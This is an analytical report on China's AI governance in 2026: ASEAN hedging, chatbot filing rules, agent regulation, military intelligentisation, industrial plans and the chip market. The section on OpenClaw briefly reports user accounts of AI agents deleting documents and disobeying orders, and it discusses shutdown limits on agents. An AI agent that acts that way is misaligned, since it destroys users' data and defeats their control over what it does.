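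Individual officials, however, say much the same. In May 2025 Malaysia's home affairs minister, Saifuddin Nasution bin Ismail, told a Fortune forum that "we do not need to choose sides" and that the country had chosen to work with both. Singapore, far richer than most of its neighbours, was more guarded. In September 2026 its digital ministry told parliament, in reply to a question, that the government had received an invitation to WAICO and was considering it alongside its other engagements (MDDI, *Singapore's Position on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Association*, 2026). ASEAN had no common position on WAICO or on Pax Silica, the American-led grouping on AI, chip and critical-mineral supply chains.

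Countries' purchases and memberships bear this out, at least for the larger economies. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) reports that Malaysia's policy of neutrality includes access to chips from both Nvidia and Huawei. In Indonesia and India, the decision whether to join WAICO has not settled the choice of supplier. Indonesia is a founding member, yet a data centre campus on its island of Batam is due to run 170,000 Nvidia accelerators from early 2027. India's government keeps its distance from WAICO, but India's World describes some Indian start-ups that begin work on American models and then move to Chinese open-weight ones to save money.

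It is less certain whether the two powers will keep allowing this. In January 2026 Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed Pax Silica, said he was not interested in a "purity test" for its members. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed WAICO's founding agreement in July. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading international institution for AI, according to Xinhua. In August Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to 35 countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, quotes the letter's warning that "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change. Southeast Asia is used to such pressure, but Dylan Loh, a foreign policy scholar quoted in NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over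 their AI blocs* (2026), says the major powers are now much more willing to apply it publicly.

Pressure of this kind can also strengthen the case for keeping two suppliers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict its most advanced models to American nationals, and later lifted the order. Wong and colleagues see this as a reason for Southeast Asian states not to commit themselves to the United States. Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation extends this reasoning to China, since either country could cut off access overnight.

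Countries can hedge in this way only if they have something to bargain with and more than one offer they can afford. Malaysia has 13 per cent of the world's outsourced chip assembly, testing and packaging, but it needs 50,000 engineers and produces only 5,000 engineering graduates a year. Indonesia has land and potential for power generation. Cambodia and Laos have far smaller digital industries, and Wong and colleagues think that building basic capacity matters much more for them than balancing between the powers.

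The hedging argument also does not answer Caster's main concern. A government can decline to endorse China's principles while its officials attend Chinese courses, its companies build on Chinese models and its engineers work to Chinese specifications. If influence spreads through this routine contact, it will barely show in summit declarations.

### The facts in dispute

Beijing and its various critics differ on eight questions that evidence could help to answer:

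1. When political control and economic growth conflict, which of them do Chinese officials give up?
2. Do companies use AI more, or more productively, because of the state's industrial plans?
3. What do pupils in China actually learn from AI lessons, and do schools outside the rich cities have the means to teach them?
4. Do Chinese models spread abroad because of state policy, or because they are cheap, capable and free to download?
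5. Will Beijing let foreigners keep using the strongest Chinese models as these become more valuable and more dangerous?
6. Do China's training and aid leave developing countries able to build and run AI themselves, or mainly make them customers?
7. How many technical standards for AI does China really shape, and does anyone follow them?
8. Does WAICO lead its members to do anything, at the UN or at home, that they would not have done through bilateral deals with China?

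## Does national security or economic growth come first?

Chinese leaders maintain that they do not have to choose between security and growth. Their stock phrase is "ensuring both development and security", which the Party's Central Committee used again in October 2026 when it endorsed the Politburo's work over the past year, according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). The phrase gives officials little help in deciding whether a company may release a popular product that could do harm. In practice, their decision depends on which harm they have in mind, because Chinese policy treats AI as a security matter for four different reasons.

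### How AI became a security matter

In April 2014 Xi set out a "holistic" concept of national security, which is still official doctrine. It originally covered eleven fields, including politics, the military, the economy, culture, society, technology and information, and the leadership has since added others. Political security, which means the survival of Party rule, is the foundation for the rest. A definition this wide was bound to include AI eventually. In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, the Party's National Security Commission called for better governance of data and AI security.

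The Politburo held its second study session on AI on 25 April 2025, after one in 2018. The topic was the "development and supervision" of AI, and Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. In Xinhua's summary, Xi spoke mostly about research, industry, computing power and talent, but also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. Xi wanted "autonomously controllable" hardware and software, which no foreign supplier can cut off, and also wanted AI itself to be controllable. These are separate goals, since a model that runs entirely on Chinese chips could still do things its operators never intended.

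The 15th Five-Year Plan calls for both national security and economic growth but does not rank them. In the translation published by WKO, the guiding principles keep economic development as the "central task", while the chapter on national security puts political security "at the top of the agenda" and promises to uphold "the security of state power, the institutional system, and ideology". An official can therefore cite the plan as easily to hold back a product as to promote it. For AI, the plan provides for stronger algorithm registration and security assessment, and for rules on who is liable when something goes wrong. It also calls for using AI for security, in policing, internet control and early warning.

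The four concerns, with the main rule or programme for each, are:

- Dependence on foreign technology: the plan's programme for core technologies, and the security review of foreign investment.
- Control of information and social stability: the generative AI measures of 2023, and the "Qinglang" campaigns against online rumours and other "disorder".
- Misuse and accidents, including cyberattacks: the amended Cybersecurity Law, and the opinions on AI agents of May 2026.
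- Military power: the army's programme of "intelligentisation", and the plan's measures for bringing civilian technology into the armed forces.

Reducing foreign dependence usually serves growth too, since spending on a domestic chip industry contributes to both. The two aims can conflict when the owners of a Chinese company want to sell it. In late April 2026, the office that reviews foreign investment blocked a foreign acquisition of Manus, which makes general-purpose AI agents, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* (2026) interprets this as a signal that Beijing now regards agents as a strategically sensitive industry. The decision deprived investors of a sale and may make others warier of Chinese start-ups. But keeping a promising company at home is also an industrial aim, so Manus is a weaker example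 of Beijing putting security before growth than it looks.

### What a company must do to launch a chatbot

Political control affects companies most directly through the rules on generative AI. China has no general AI law. A company has to comply with a series of separate rules, each written for a particular use of the technology. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's guide, confirms that the newest rules supplement the older ones and do not replace them. In late 2026 the main ones are:

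| Rule | In force since | Main demand on a public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | File the algorithm |
| Deepfake ("deep synthesis") rules | 10 January 2023 | Verify users' identity, label content |
| Interim Measures for generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Assess and file the service, control training data and output |
| Labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Add visible and hidden labels |
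| Amended Cybersecurity Law | 1 January 2026 | Meet general network security duties, with higher fines |
| Ethical review measures | Issued 20 March 2026 | Set up an ethics committee if the work carries ethical risks |
| Measures on human-like interaction | 15 July 2026 | Extra duties for AI companions |

Suppose that a company in Hangzhou has trained its own language model and wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. It would go through roughly these steps:

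1. The company works out which procedure applies. Official clearance is compulsory for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase that in practice covers almost any chatbot open to the public. Because the company has its own model, it must complete a filing with the national regulator, the CAC. If it merely called somebody else's filed model through an API, it would need only a simpler registration with the local cyberspace office.
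2. It assesses the model's security by sampling the training data and putting test questions to the chatbot. Under the version of the standard that TC260 issued in 2024, a model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions in a bank of forbidden ones. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those in another bank, which includes questions about China's political system and history. A developer therefore cannot pass by making the chatbot refuse to discuss politics at all.
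3. It submits the results through the local cyberspace office and waits for the national regulator to complete the filing. It files its algorithm separately.
4. After the launch it displays the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product page.
5. It checks users' real identities, handles their complaints and keeps illegal content out of the answers. If such content gets through, the company must stop it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.
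6. It puts a visible notice on AI-generated material and a hidden one in the file's metadata, so that other platforms can recognise the material when somebody reposts it.

The regulator's own figures give some idea of how much this slows companies down. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice on completed filings, reports that 1,245 services had completed a filing by 31 October 2026 and another 955 applications had registered locally. The totals on 30 June were 988 and 598, according to the technology news site TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The regulator completed 120 filings in May and June, 124 in July and August, and 133 in September and October. New local registrations rose much faster over the same periods, from 68 to 133 to 224.

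The filing system is evidently not stifling the industry. But the notices contain no figures for refusals or waiting times, so nobody outside the regulator can tell how many companies gave up or made a product duller to pass.

If the Hangzhou company decides to sell an AI companion, which simulates a personality and keeps up an emotional relationship with the user, it must also send a safety assessment to the provincial cyberspace office before the launch, and another when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. It may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. If a user shows signs of addiction, it must display a reminder of the time spent after every two hours of continuous use. If a user talks of suicide, it must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Much of this is ordinary consumer protection, but the list of forbidden content opens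 with threats to national security and subversion of state power. A CAC official quoted in China Daily listed healthy development, national security and the rights of individuals together as the aims.

Fines for breaking the companion rules are small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases and up to 200,000 yuan where someone's life or health is harmed. An order to close the service would hurt a company far more. App stores must also check that a companion app has cleared its assessment before listing it. The amended Cybersecurity Law carries heavier fines, up to 10 million yuan according to Lusheng Law Firm's *Revisions to Cybersecurity Law Completed* (2025). It also applies more widely to conduct outside China, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026).

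The amendment also gave the Cybersecurity Law its first article on AI, Article 20. *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025), from the business news outlet Caixin, described this as embedding AI governance in "a fundamental national security law". The description is correct, but it makes the article sound stricter than it is, because the article is in large part a promise to help the industry. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2025), Article 20 first commits the state to supporting basic research, algorithms and infrastructure, then turns to ethics, risk monitoring and supervision. It places no new duty on the Hangzhou company. *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025), an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that legislators added Article 20 after some of their colleagues, local governments and members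 of the public had asked for support for innovation as well as protection against risk.

A general AI law may follow. Caixin reported that Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, promised on 3 November 2026 to speed up work on a basic and comprehensive law. Companies have reason to wait and see, because the State Council had already included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024.

### AI agents: deployment first

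Officials have been much more relaxed about accidents and misuse, at least until something goes wrong in public. The clearest case is OpenClaw, an open-source program for building AI assistants that carry out commands for their users. It became a craze in China in March 2026. *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine* (2026), an article from the American think tank CFR, cites a count by the company SecurityScorecard of 85,000 active copies in China in the middle of that month, compared with 48,900 in the United States. Hundreds of people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers install it. City governments, competing to show support for a favoured technology, offered free computing credits and cash rewards.

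Some users then reported that their agents had deleted documents or disobeyed orders. The industry ministry and other bodies issued warnings, and the national computer emergency response team published guidance for users, developers and cloud companies. Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team issued advisory on secure deployment* dates one of the team's advisories to 17 April. The authorities banned the program in state-owned enterprises, and several schools banned it too. Private users and start-ups kept using the program, which the authorities did not ban for the general public and which cities had been paying people to use. The restrictions fell mainly on state-run institutions, where an accident could expose official data.

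On 8 May the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued joint opinions on AI agents. *China Accelerates AI Agent Governance amid Emerging Security Risks* (2026), an official news report republished by the People's Government of Hunan Province, links them to the growing number of flaws in open-source software. The opinions divide an agent's decisions into those that only the user may take, those that need the user's permission and those that the agent may take alone, with users keeping the final say. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the opinions rely on companies to assess themselves.

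Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls this a "familiar dual-track playbook" of faster development and stronger security. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), which includes a translation of the opinions, instead sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". The text supports that second reading, since the opinions promote agents in research, industry and public services but leave many of their safeguards for officials to "explore" or "study" later.

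Geopolitechs also reports why many Chinese experts find this acceptable. They think Americans who warn about agents running out of control assume that an agent has unlimited resources and permissions, whereas people can impose hard limits through computing quotas, spending ceilings, access rights and the power to shut a system down. The argument has merit, but it depends on somebody setting those limits. The OpenClaw users who lost their files had given an agent broad access to their computers because that made it useful, and a company under pressure to automate faces the same temptation. A spending ceiling also doesn't stop an agent from attacking other people's systems within its budget.

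### The army's "intelligentised" warfare

Military power is the one concern for which the chatbot rules are largely irrelevant. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) describes its modernisation as three overlapping processes: mechanisation, which supplies vehicles, ships and aircraft; informatisation, which links them through sensors and networks; and "intelligentisation", which uses AI to sort information, assist commanders and direct unmanned weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper stated that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". The five-year plan now calls for the PLA to make more use of its data and to "fast-track" unmanned and intelligent combat forces, along with the means to counter an enemy's.

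*China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare* (Nishanth P, 2026), an article for the defence publisher Janes, treats this shift as the plan's military priority and lists AI, autonomous systems, networked information infrastructure and emerging technologies as the areas of emphasis. Neither the plan nor the article shows how far the PLA has progressed. The plan's chapter on military modernisation does not mention human control over weapons. The State Council's information office endorsed that principle in its white paper on global governance in June 2026, three months after the legislature adopted the plan.

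A separate chapter of the plan covers the military's links to civilian industry. It calls for better channels for the armed forces to adopt civilian science and technology, compatible military and civilian standards, and major infrastructure that meets defence requirements. The stated aim is to strengthen defence and the economy at the same time. A military customer can bring a company extra income, but it can also cause trouble abroad, because foreign governments that see little separation between Chinese laboratories and the PLA have a reason to refuse to supply them with chips. The pursuit of security can therefore slow growth even if no Chinese regulator intervenes, but the plan does not estimate by how much.

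### Which aim gives way

Some readers find an answer in the tone of the five-year plan. In a Caixin commentary, *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, Chen (2026) calls the plan "remarkably subdued" about AI, which is curious given that Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 top models on one index at the time. The plan's details partly support this reading. It promises "unconventional measures" ("extraordinary measures" in other translations) to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI appears instead in the next section, with quantum technology and biotechnology, under a milder promise to strengthen "strategic technology deployment". The plan gives half a sentence to exploring possible routes to general AI, and it calls for government offices to adopt language models in a "safe,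 prudent, and orderly manner".

The plan is cautious, but less broadly than Chen's title suggests. The items it singles out for extraordinary measures include chips and basic software, which AI developers badly need. In other chapters, the plan commits officials to "fully implement" the AI+ initiative and anticipates "revolutionary advances in productivity". Its subdued tone may also reflect worries about jobs rather than security, since it promises to strengthen AI's "employment-creating potential".

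Changes between a draft and a final rule are better evidence, because they show what officials were prepared to drop. The draft generative AI measures of April 2023 required a chatbot's output to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final version, in July, required only effective steps to improve accuracy, and it exempted organisations that do not offer their models to the public. *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance* (2026), a post on Tech Jacks Solutions' trade blog, reports that the December 2025 draft of the companion rules also covered far more products than the final version, which excludes customer-service bots and productivity tools. Neither case proves that companies lobbied successfully, and some of the narrowing may simply be better drafting. In both cases, however, regulators relaxed the accuracy requirement or narrowed the scope but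 kept the ban on politically forbidden content.

China has regulated generative AI from the start, rather than gradually bringing a young industry under control. The deepfake rules took effect within six weeks of ChatGPT's release, and the measures on generative AI within nine months. *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (China Daily, 2026) covers a report that describes a move away from "a focus solely on technological development", but generative AI never had such a period. The rules have since changed mostly in their detail. Zhao (2026), in *China's new AI rules*, sees a shift from broad principles to operational duties that depend on the level of risk. Such duties can make compliance easier for a company whose product counts as low-risk.

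On this evidence, officials do not trade political control for growth, but they accept a good deal of risk from accidents and misuse to get growth. So far, however, they have not had to give up much growth to keep political control, because Chinese companies have paid for filters, tests and moderators and still produced some of the world's best models. Nobody knows what officials would do if keeping control meant giving up a lot of growth.

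Several events would help show which comes first. If the CAC held back an important model for months because of its political answers while foreign rivals moved ahead, and the leadership then overruled the CAC, growth would have taken priority in an area where it has so far come second. A serious accident with a widely used agent would show whether regulators are willing to recall a national champion's product. The general AI law, when a draft appears, may require tests for dangerous capabilities before release, with penalties heavy enough to matter to a large company, or it may consist mainly of promises of support, as Article 20 does. The CAC could also answer part of the question now by publishing how many filings it refuses, how long the others take and why.

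## Do the state's industrial plans change how AI is built and used?

About 250 million people in China, or roughly 18% of the population, were using generative AI at the end of 2024, according to 国家数据局's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), the yearly report of the National Data Administration. That was eight months before the State Council told officials to promote AI in its AI+ opinions. Growth since then therefore doesn't prove that the plans work. They have an effect only if they get companies and customers to do something they would not have done anyway. The evidence for this is much stronger for chips than for the use of AI in ordinary businesses.

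### The two main plans and their numbers

In the AI+ opinions of August 2025, China's State Council asks officials to spread AI in six fields:

- Science and technology: models for research, shared scientific datasets and quicker progress from laboratory to product.
- Industry: AI in design, testing, production and operations, including on farms and in services such as finance and logistics.
- Consumption: digital assistants, connected cars, AI phones, home devices and robots.
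- Public welfare: new ways of working and learning, help with medical diagnosis, and care for children and the elderly.
- Governance: government services, public tendering, disaster warning, policing and environmental monitoring.
- Global cooperation: open technology, help for developing countries and common rules.

The State Council wants AI combined "broadly and deeply" with all six areas by 2027, and adoption of smart devices and agents above 70 per cent. By 2030, adoption should exceed 90 per cent and the "intelligent economy" should be a major source of growth. By 2035, China should have "fully entered" a new stage of development, a goal with no figure attached. The 2017 plan set targets in yuan for the size of the AI industry, but the State Council now asks only that the core industries grow "rapidly".

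The 15th Five-Year Plan deals more with what AI developers need. In WKO's translation, it provides for high-performance AI chips and the basic software to run them, high-density memory, chip-making equipment, and better manufacturing at both advanced and mature process nodes (generations of chip technology). Officials are to expand national clusters of data centres, study whether to build ultra-large ones, place them near green electricity and lower the cost of computing for small companies. None of these provisions includes a number.

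The plan does set a target for a wider category, the core industries of the digital economy, whose share of GDP should rise from 10.5 per cent in 2024 to 12.5 per cent in 2030. The target is "anticipatory", which means the government expects the result but does not bind officials to deliver it. To reach it, these industries would have to grow about 3 per cent a year faster than the economy.

This is a poor measure of AI policy, because the category also includes telecommunications, cloud computing and other digital businesses. Xinhua reported that China's core AI industries were worth 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, less than 1 per cent of a GDP of 140 trillion. If the 1.2 trillion is sales, AI's share is even smaller, since GDP counts only the value that each business adds. China could reach 12.5 per cent through electronics and telecoms even if AI fell short of expectations.

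### What the 70 and 90 per cent targets count

In the Chinese text of the opinions, the two percentages refer to the *pujilü* (普及率), or rate of spread, of "new-generation smart terminals, agents and other applications". Terminals are devices that people use, presumably including AI glasses. 邹 (2026), a Xinhua reporter, describes a customs officer in Hangzhou who looked at a parcel through such glasses in July 2026 and got a warning that it probably contained a controlled drug.

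English versions make the State Council's target less clear. CSET's translation uses "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, although the Chinese word is the same, and omits the "other applications" that Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Stocks Jump After China Issues Guideline* includes. State media were even less precise. Beijing Review's *China's AI blueprint* (2025) gives the figures as the penetration rate of "AI technology", while Lin's *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society* (2025) refers to 70 per cent adoption of AI applications "in six priority areas". Some press reports go further and describe the 2030 target as "AI in 90 per cent of the economy", but the State Council's sentence mentions neither industries nor output. Geopolitechs' *China releases AI Plus policy* offers a more plausible reading, in which over 70 per cent of people would use AI tools as routinely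 as they now use mobile payments.

The 70 per cent figure has no stated denominator. For example, ten firms might have 1,000 employees between them. One large firm has 640 staff, 100 of whom work with an AI system that inspects products on the line. The other nine firms have 40 staff each. Six of them have bought an AI agent for the office, which five people in each firm use, and the remaining three use no AI.

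| What officials count | Result |
|---|---|
| Firms with at least one AI device or agent | 7 of 10, or 70% |
| Firms that use AI in production | 1 of 10, or 10% |
| Large firms that use AI in production | 1 of 1, or 100% |
| Employees whose firm has some AI | 880 of 1,000, or 88% |
| Employees who use AI themselves | 130 of 1,000, or 13% |

All five rates describe the same firms on the same day, so an official who wanted to report success could easily choose one that showed it.

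An earlier Chinese plan for 5G mobile networks was clearer. Its annex, *5G 应用发展主要指标*, defines each of its seven indicators. The *pujilü* was the number of 5G phone users divided by the national population, with a target of 40 per cent. Companies had a separate indicator, *shentoulü* (渗透率), the share of large industrial firms that used 5G in production or operations, with a target of 35 per cent. It is reasonable to infer from the wording, though not certain, that the State Council had the same distinction in mind in 2025. If so, its target concerns people and is a poor measure of adoption in factories.

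Part of the gap has since closed. In 2026 the industry ministry and other agencies introduced national standards, GB/Z 177—2026, which define AI terminals, grade them and specify how to test them, according to 中国电子报, a Chinese electronics newspaper. Which grade counts toward the target could decide whether China meets it. If a phone with a few AI functions qualifies, the rate will rise as people replace their old phones, even if they never use those functions.

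### The tools officials have

The State Council wants more "patient capital", meaning investment from backers who can wait years for a return, and the government has set up a National AI Industry Investment Fund to finance projects and attract other investors. Banks are a larger source of money. In DigiChina's forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute reports that loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, and that some big banks were aiming to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30 per cent. These loans cover far more than AI. State money changes what companies build only when it funds projects that private investors would have turned down.

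**Computing vouchers** pay part of a company's bill for rented computing power or for the use of a model. The central government encourages local governments to issue them, so what a company can get depends on where it is and how much money its city has. This reliance on local budgets is a growing problem. The *China Bulletin* (2026) of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, notes that China's general budget revenue fell in 2025, for the first time in over thirty years outside the pandemic, and that local governments carry large unproductive debts.

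**Procurement.** Under the five-year plan, government bodies are to buy computing services and more "independently innovated" products. Ministries also support the first buyers of a new Chinese machine or program, who take a risk on an unproven product. This is probably the tool that matters most to a young chip company, because engineers find many faults only when a customer runs the product at scale.

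China's "East Data, West Computing" programme steers data centres to the west of the country, where land and electricity are cheap. Officials are also building a national network to send work to centres with spare capacity. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, writing in DigiChina's forum, sees this as a response to American chip controls. Because China cannot easily get more advanced chips, she argues, it has to use those it has more efficiently. China's cloud utilisation rate is about 28 per cent, against roughly 60 per cent in the United States, according to a state-backed think tank. Many state-owned enterprises and agencies compete for the same scarce chips to run their own small data centres, and use them less efficiently than Alibaba or Huawei would.

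**Pilot cities and test sites.** Driverless taxis are the clearest example of government permission changing how AI is used. Law professor Angela Huyue Zhang points out in the same forum that they had spread to more than 20 Chinese cities by early 2026, compared with six in the United States, although American companies such as Waymo began experimenting years earlier. Chinese authorities had set up trial zones and gradually written rules on liability and insurance. The number of cities doesn't show how many rides people take, but the state's role is hard to dispute, because a driverless car cannot legally carry passengers until a government allows it. Most uses of AI, including office software and factory inspection, need no such permission, so the example doesn't apply to them.

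### From a central plan to a steelworks

Sector plans turn the general aims into concrete goals for industry. The most detailed so far is the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which the industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other bodies completed four months after the AI+ opinions. By 2027 they want three to five general-purpose models in extensive use in manufacturing, 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets, 500 typical uses and 1,000 "benchmark" enterprises for others to copy. An appendix covers each industry separately.

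For steel, the ministry wants models that watch equipment, predict the properties of the finished metal, adjust the settings of the process, trace defects to their cause and schedule orders. An imaginary steelworks in Hebei province, which finds too many flaws in its steel only after rolling, might meet the policy like this:

1. Assessors rate how far the plant has already automated and digitised its work.
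2. A visiting team of experts, part of a ministry campaign called the "In-Depth Tour", suggests where AI could help. The managers choose surface inspection.
3. They pick a supplier, perhaps from a directory of recommended ones that an industry association publishes.
4. The supplier adapts a steel-industry model to the plant's own images and production records. A public steel dataset, which the ministry also wants, would make this cheaper.
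5. The city covers part of the computing bill with a voucher, if it offers one.
6. The plant runs the model alongside its human inspectors and compares the results. Only later, if at all, does it let the software change the settings of the mill.
7. If the system works, the ministry can list it as one of the 500 typical uses and send other steelmakers to look at it.

The policy doesn't require the steelworks to buy anything. It lowers the cost, supplies information and gives the manager something to show visiting officials, but the purchase still has to pay for itself by reducing scrap or complaints. State-owned steelmakers are in a different position because the ministry expects central state enterprises to adopt AI first and offer their plants for large-scale trials.

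The ministry's targets do not measure whether its plans succeed. A steelworks that installed its inspection system in 2023, with its own money, could become a benchmark enterprise in 2027 and count towards the total. The ministry also promises indicators to monitor how industry uses AI. If these include scrap rates or output per worker, they will measure the plans' results better than the other targets do.

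### American chip controls and Chinese chips

Since October 2022, companies have needed an American licence to sell buyers in China AI chips above certain performance limits or much of the equipment for making advanced chips. The rules also cover many chips that factories outside the US make with American technology. Nvidia, the dominant supplier, designed weaker chips for the Chinese market, and the US government then tightened the limits.

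Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press (cited in ChinaTechNews.com, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). Huang later persuaded President Trump to allow sales of a more powerful chip, the H200, but by then Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips. Arcesati describes the resulting policy as "mix-and-match", in which officials let in some foreign chips for the most demanding work and keep the rest of the market for Huawei and other domestic makers while they catch up. Chinese companies need their own government's approval even to import the Nvidia chips that American rules permit, according to a Taiwanese news report, *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026).

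Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, fell to 34 per cent in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28 per cent. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports these figures from the market research firm IDC. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from more than 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit had 7 per cent of the market, Cambricon 5, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3. Together with Huawei, these companies had 47 per cent. Nine of the eleven Chinese makers that IDC follows shipped more than the year before.

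Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000, roughly twice Huawei's gain, so Huawei did not take over Nvidia's customers one for one.

Other counts differ. In *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, Li (2026) had already put the Chinese makers above half of the market in July. In late September, Eric Xu of Huawei said that its Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China, as reported in ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), though Huawei conceded that statistics on Nvidia's share are hard to collect. Xu's claim conflicts with IDC's numbers for the first half of the year, but it could still be true of the summer, or of sales measured some other way.

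Shipments are also a poor measure of computing power, since one accelerator may do several times the work of another. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) adds that IDC did not break down Nvidia's 34 per cent by product or say whether the figure included the most advanced chips, the B200 and B300. If it included them, Nvidia's share of computing power would be well above a third.

Chinese chips have struggled to train the strongest models. After DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia hardware, the authorities reportedly pushed it to use Chinese chips for the next one. According to industry reports cited by the USCC, the company then ran into unstable performance, slow connections between chips and shortcomings in Huawei's software. By April 2026 there were reports that DeepSeek had relied on Huawei and Cambricon chips for V4, its next major model. Huawei now wants its Ascend chips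 to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). That is partly a software problem, because programmers have spent years writing for Nvidia's system and must adapt their work for any other.

Government decisions have clearly changed which chips Chinese developers use, though it is harder to say which government was more responsible. American controls kept Nvidia's best products out and gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to try a less convenient supplier than years of Chinese subsidies had. Beijing's own effect is clearest after Washington relaxed its rules, when Chinese buyers could have gone back to Nvidia in large numbers but their government discouraged it. Self-reliance also has drawbacks. Arcesati describes Chinese AI companies as short of computing power, and a company that must use a weaker chip works more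 slowly or spends more on electricity.

### Evidence on use and returns

There is much less evidence on the rest of the economy. The data administration's figure of 250 million users at the end of 2024 could include both programmers who work with AI all day and people who tried a chatbot twice. It is a useful baseline, but it doesn't measure profits or output.

Official accounts of what companies gain from AI often consist of success stories. 曹, 凌 and colleagues (2025), in *实体经济和数字经济深度融合发展报告（2025）*, a report by Xinhua's website and a government software-testing centre, state that AI has markedly raised efficiency and cut costs. They gathered their material through a public call for examples of AI+ in practice, meant to serve as models for others. Companies whose projects failed had little reason to respond, so the cases can show that a use is possible but not how common it is or how much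 it earns on average.

The industry ministry's own think tank is more modest in its annual survey of the industry, 中国信息通信研究院's *人工智能产业发展研究报告 (2025 年)* (2026). It describes AI as gradually moving from being capable to being useful, and its integration with the economy as going "from shallow to deep". The wording is optimistic, but it implies that most use was still shallow at the beginning of 2026.

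National productivity figures do not help much either. The five-year plan puts growth in output per worker at 6.1 per cent in 2025, against GDP growth of 5 per cent. Output per worker grew faster than GDP because the number of workers fell. Nobody has separated AI's contribution to the 6.1 per cent from that of new machinery, better-educated workers or the closure of weak firms.

Chinese companies in "embodied" AI, which mostly means robots, raised 20 billion yuan in the first two months of 2026, according to the USCC. Beijing had named robotics as a priority for several years, and the five-year plan now does so again. But investors everywhere were putting money into robots, so the state's plans may not explain the funding. Fund managers who do follow the plan may be betting on future subsidies rather than future customers. The funding reflects investors' expectations, and returns will take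 years to appear.

### Price wars, idle data centres and duplication

When many provinces back the same industry, they tend to produce too many companies and too much capacity. The USCC argues that this is happening across Chinese manufacturing. It says firms in subsidised industries expand although demand is weak, then cut prices until none of them earns much. The bulletin presents the five-year plan as a continuation of this pattern, because the plan still favours producers over households. The USCC was created to look for economic threats from China, and that shapes what its staff write, but Chinese planners make a similar complaint. In the plan they admit to an "acute" mismatch between strong supply and weak demand, and the industry ministry warns AI companies against "rat race" competition.

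A price war among AI model developers hurts their shareholders but lets users such as steelworks afford more AI. Since the AI+ programme aims at wide use, the officials behind it might accept low profits among suppliers. If García Herrero is right, though, the developers may run out of money, and the state would then have to subsidise them, let some fail or allow prices to rise.

Data centres are harder to justify. A half-empty one saves no one money, and its chips lose value every year. Many of the half-empty centres were built when local governments were racing to meet their targets. In the plan, the central government tells officials to avoid "low-efficiency or ineffective investment" and to build computing capacity in an orderly way. Its scheduling network could bring some idle machines into use. This will work best for jobs that can wait and can run on any chip. It will help less with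 programs written for Nvidia hardware when the spare capacity is on Huawei's, or with services that need an instant response from a centre 2,000 kilometres away.

Schaefer thinks the clean-up is a sensible use of state power because officials can directly change where data centres go and how well they run. They can do little to speed up work on the remaining engineering problems in advanced chip-making. This is a fair point, though the state is partly repairing damage that its own targets caused.

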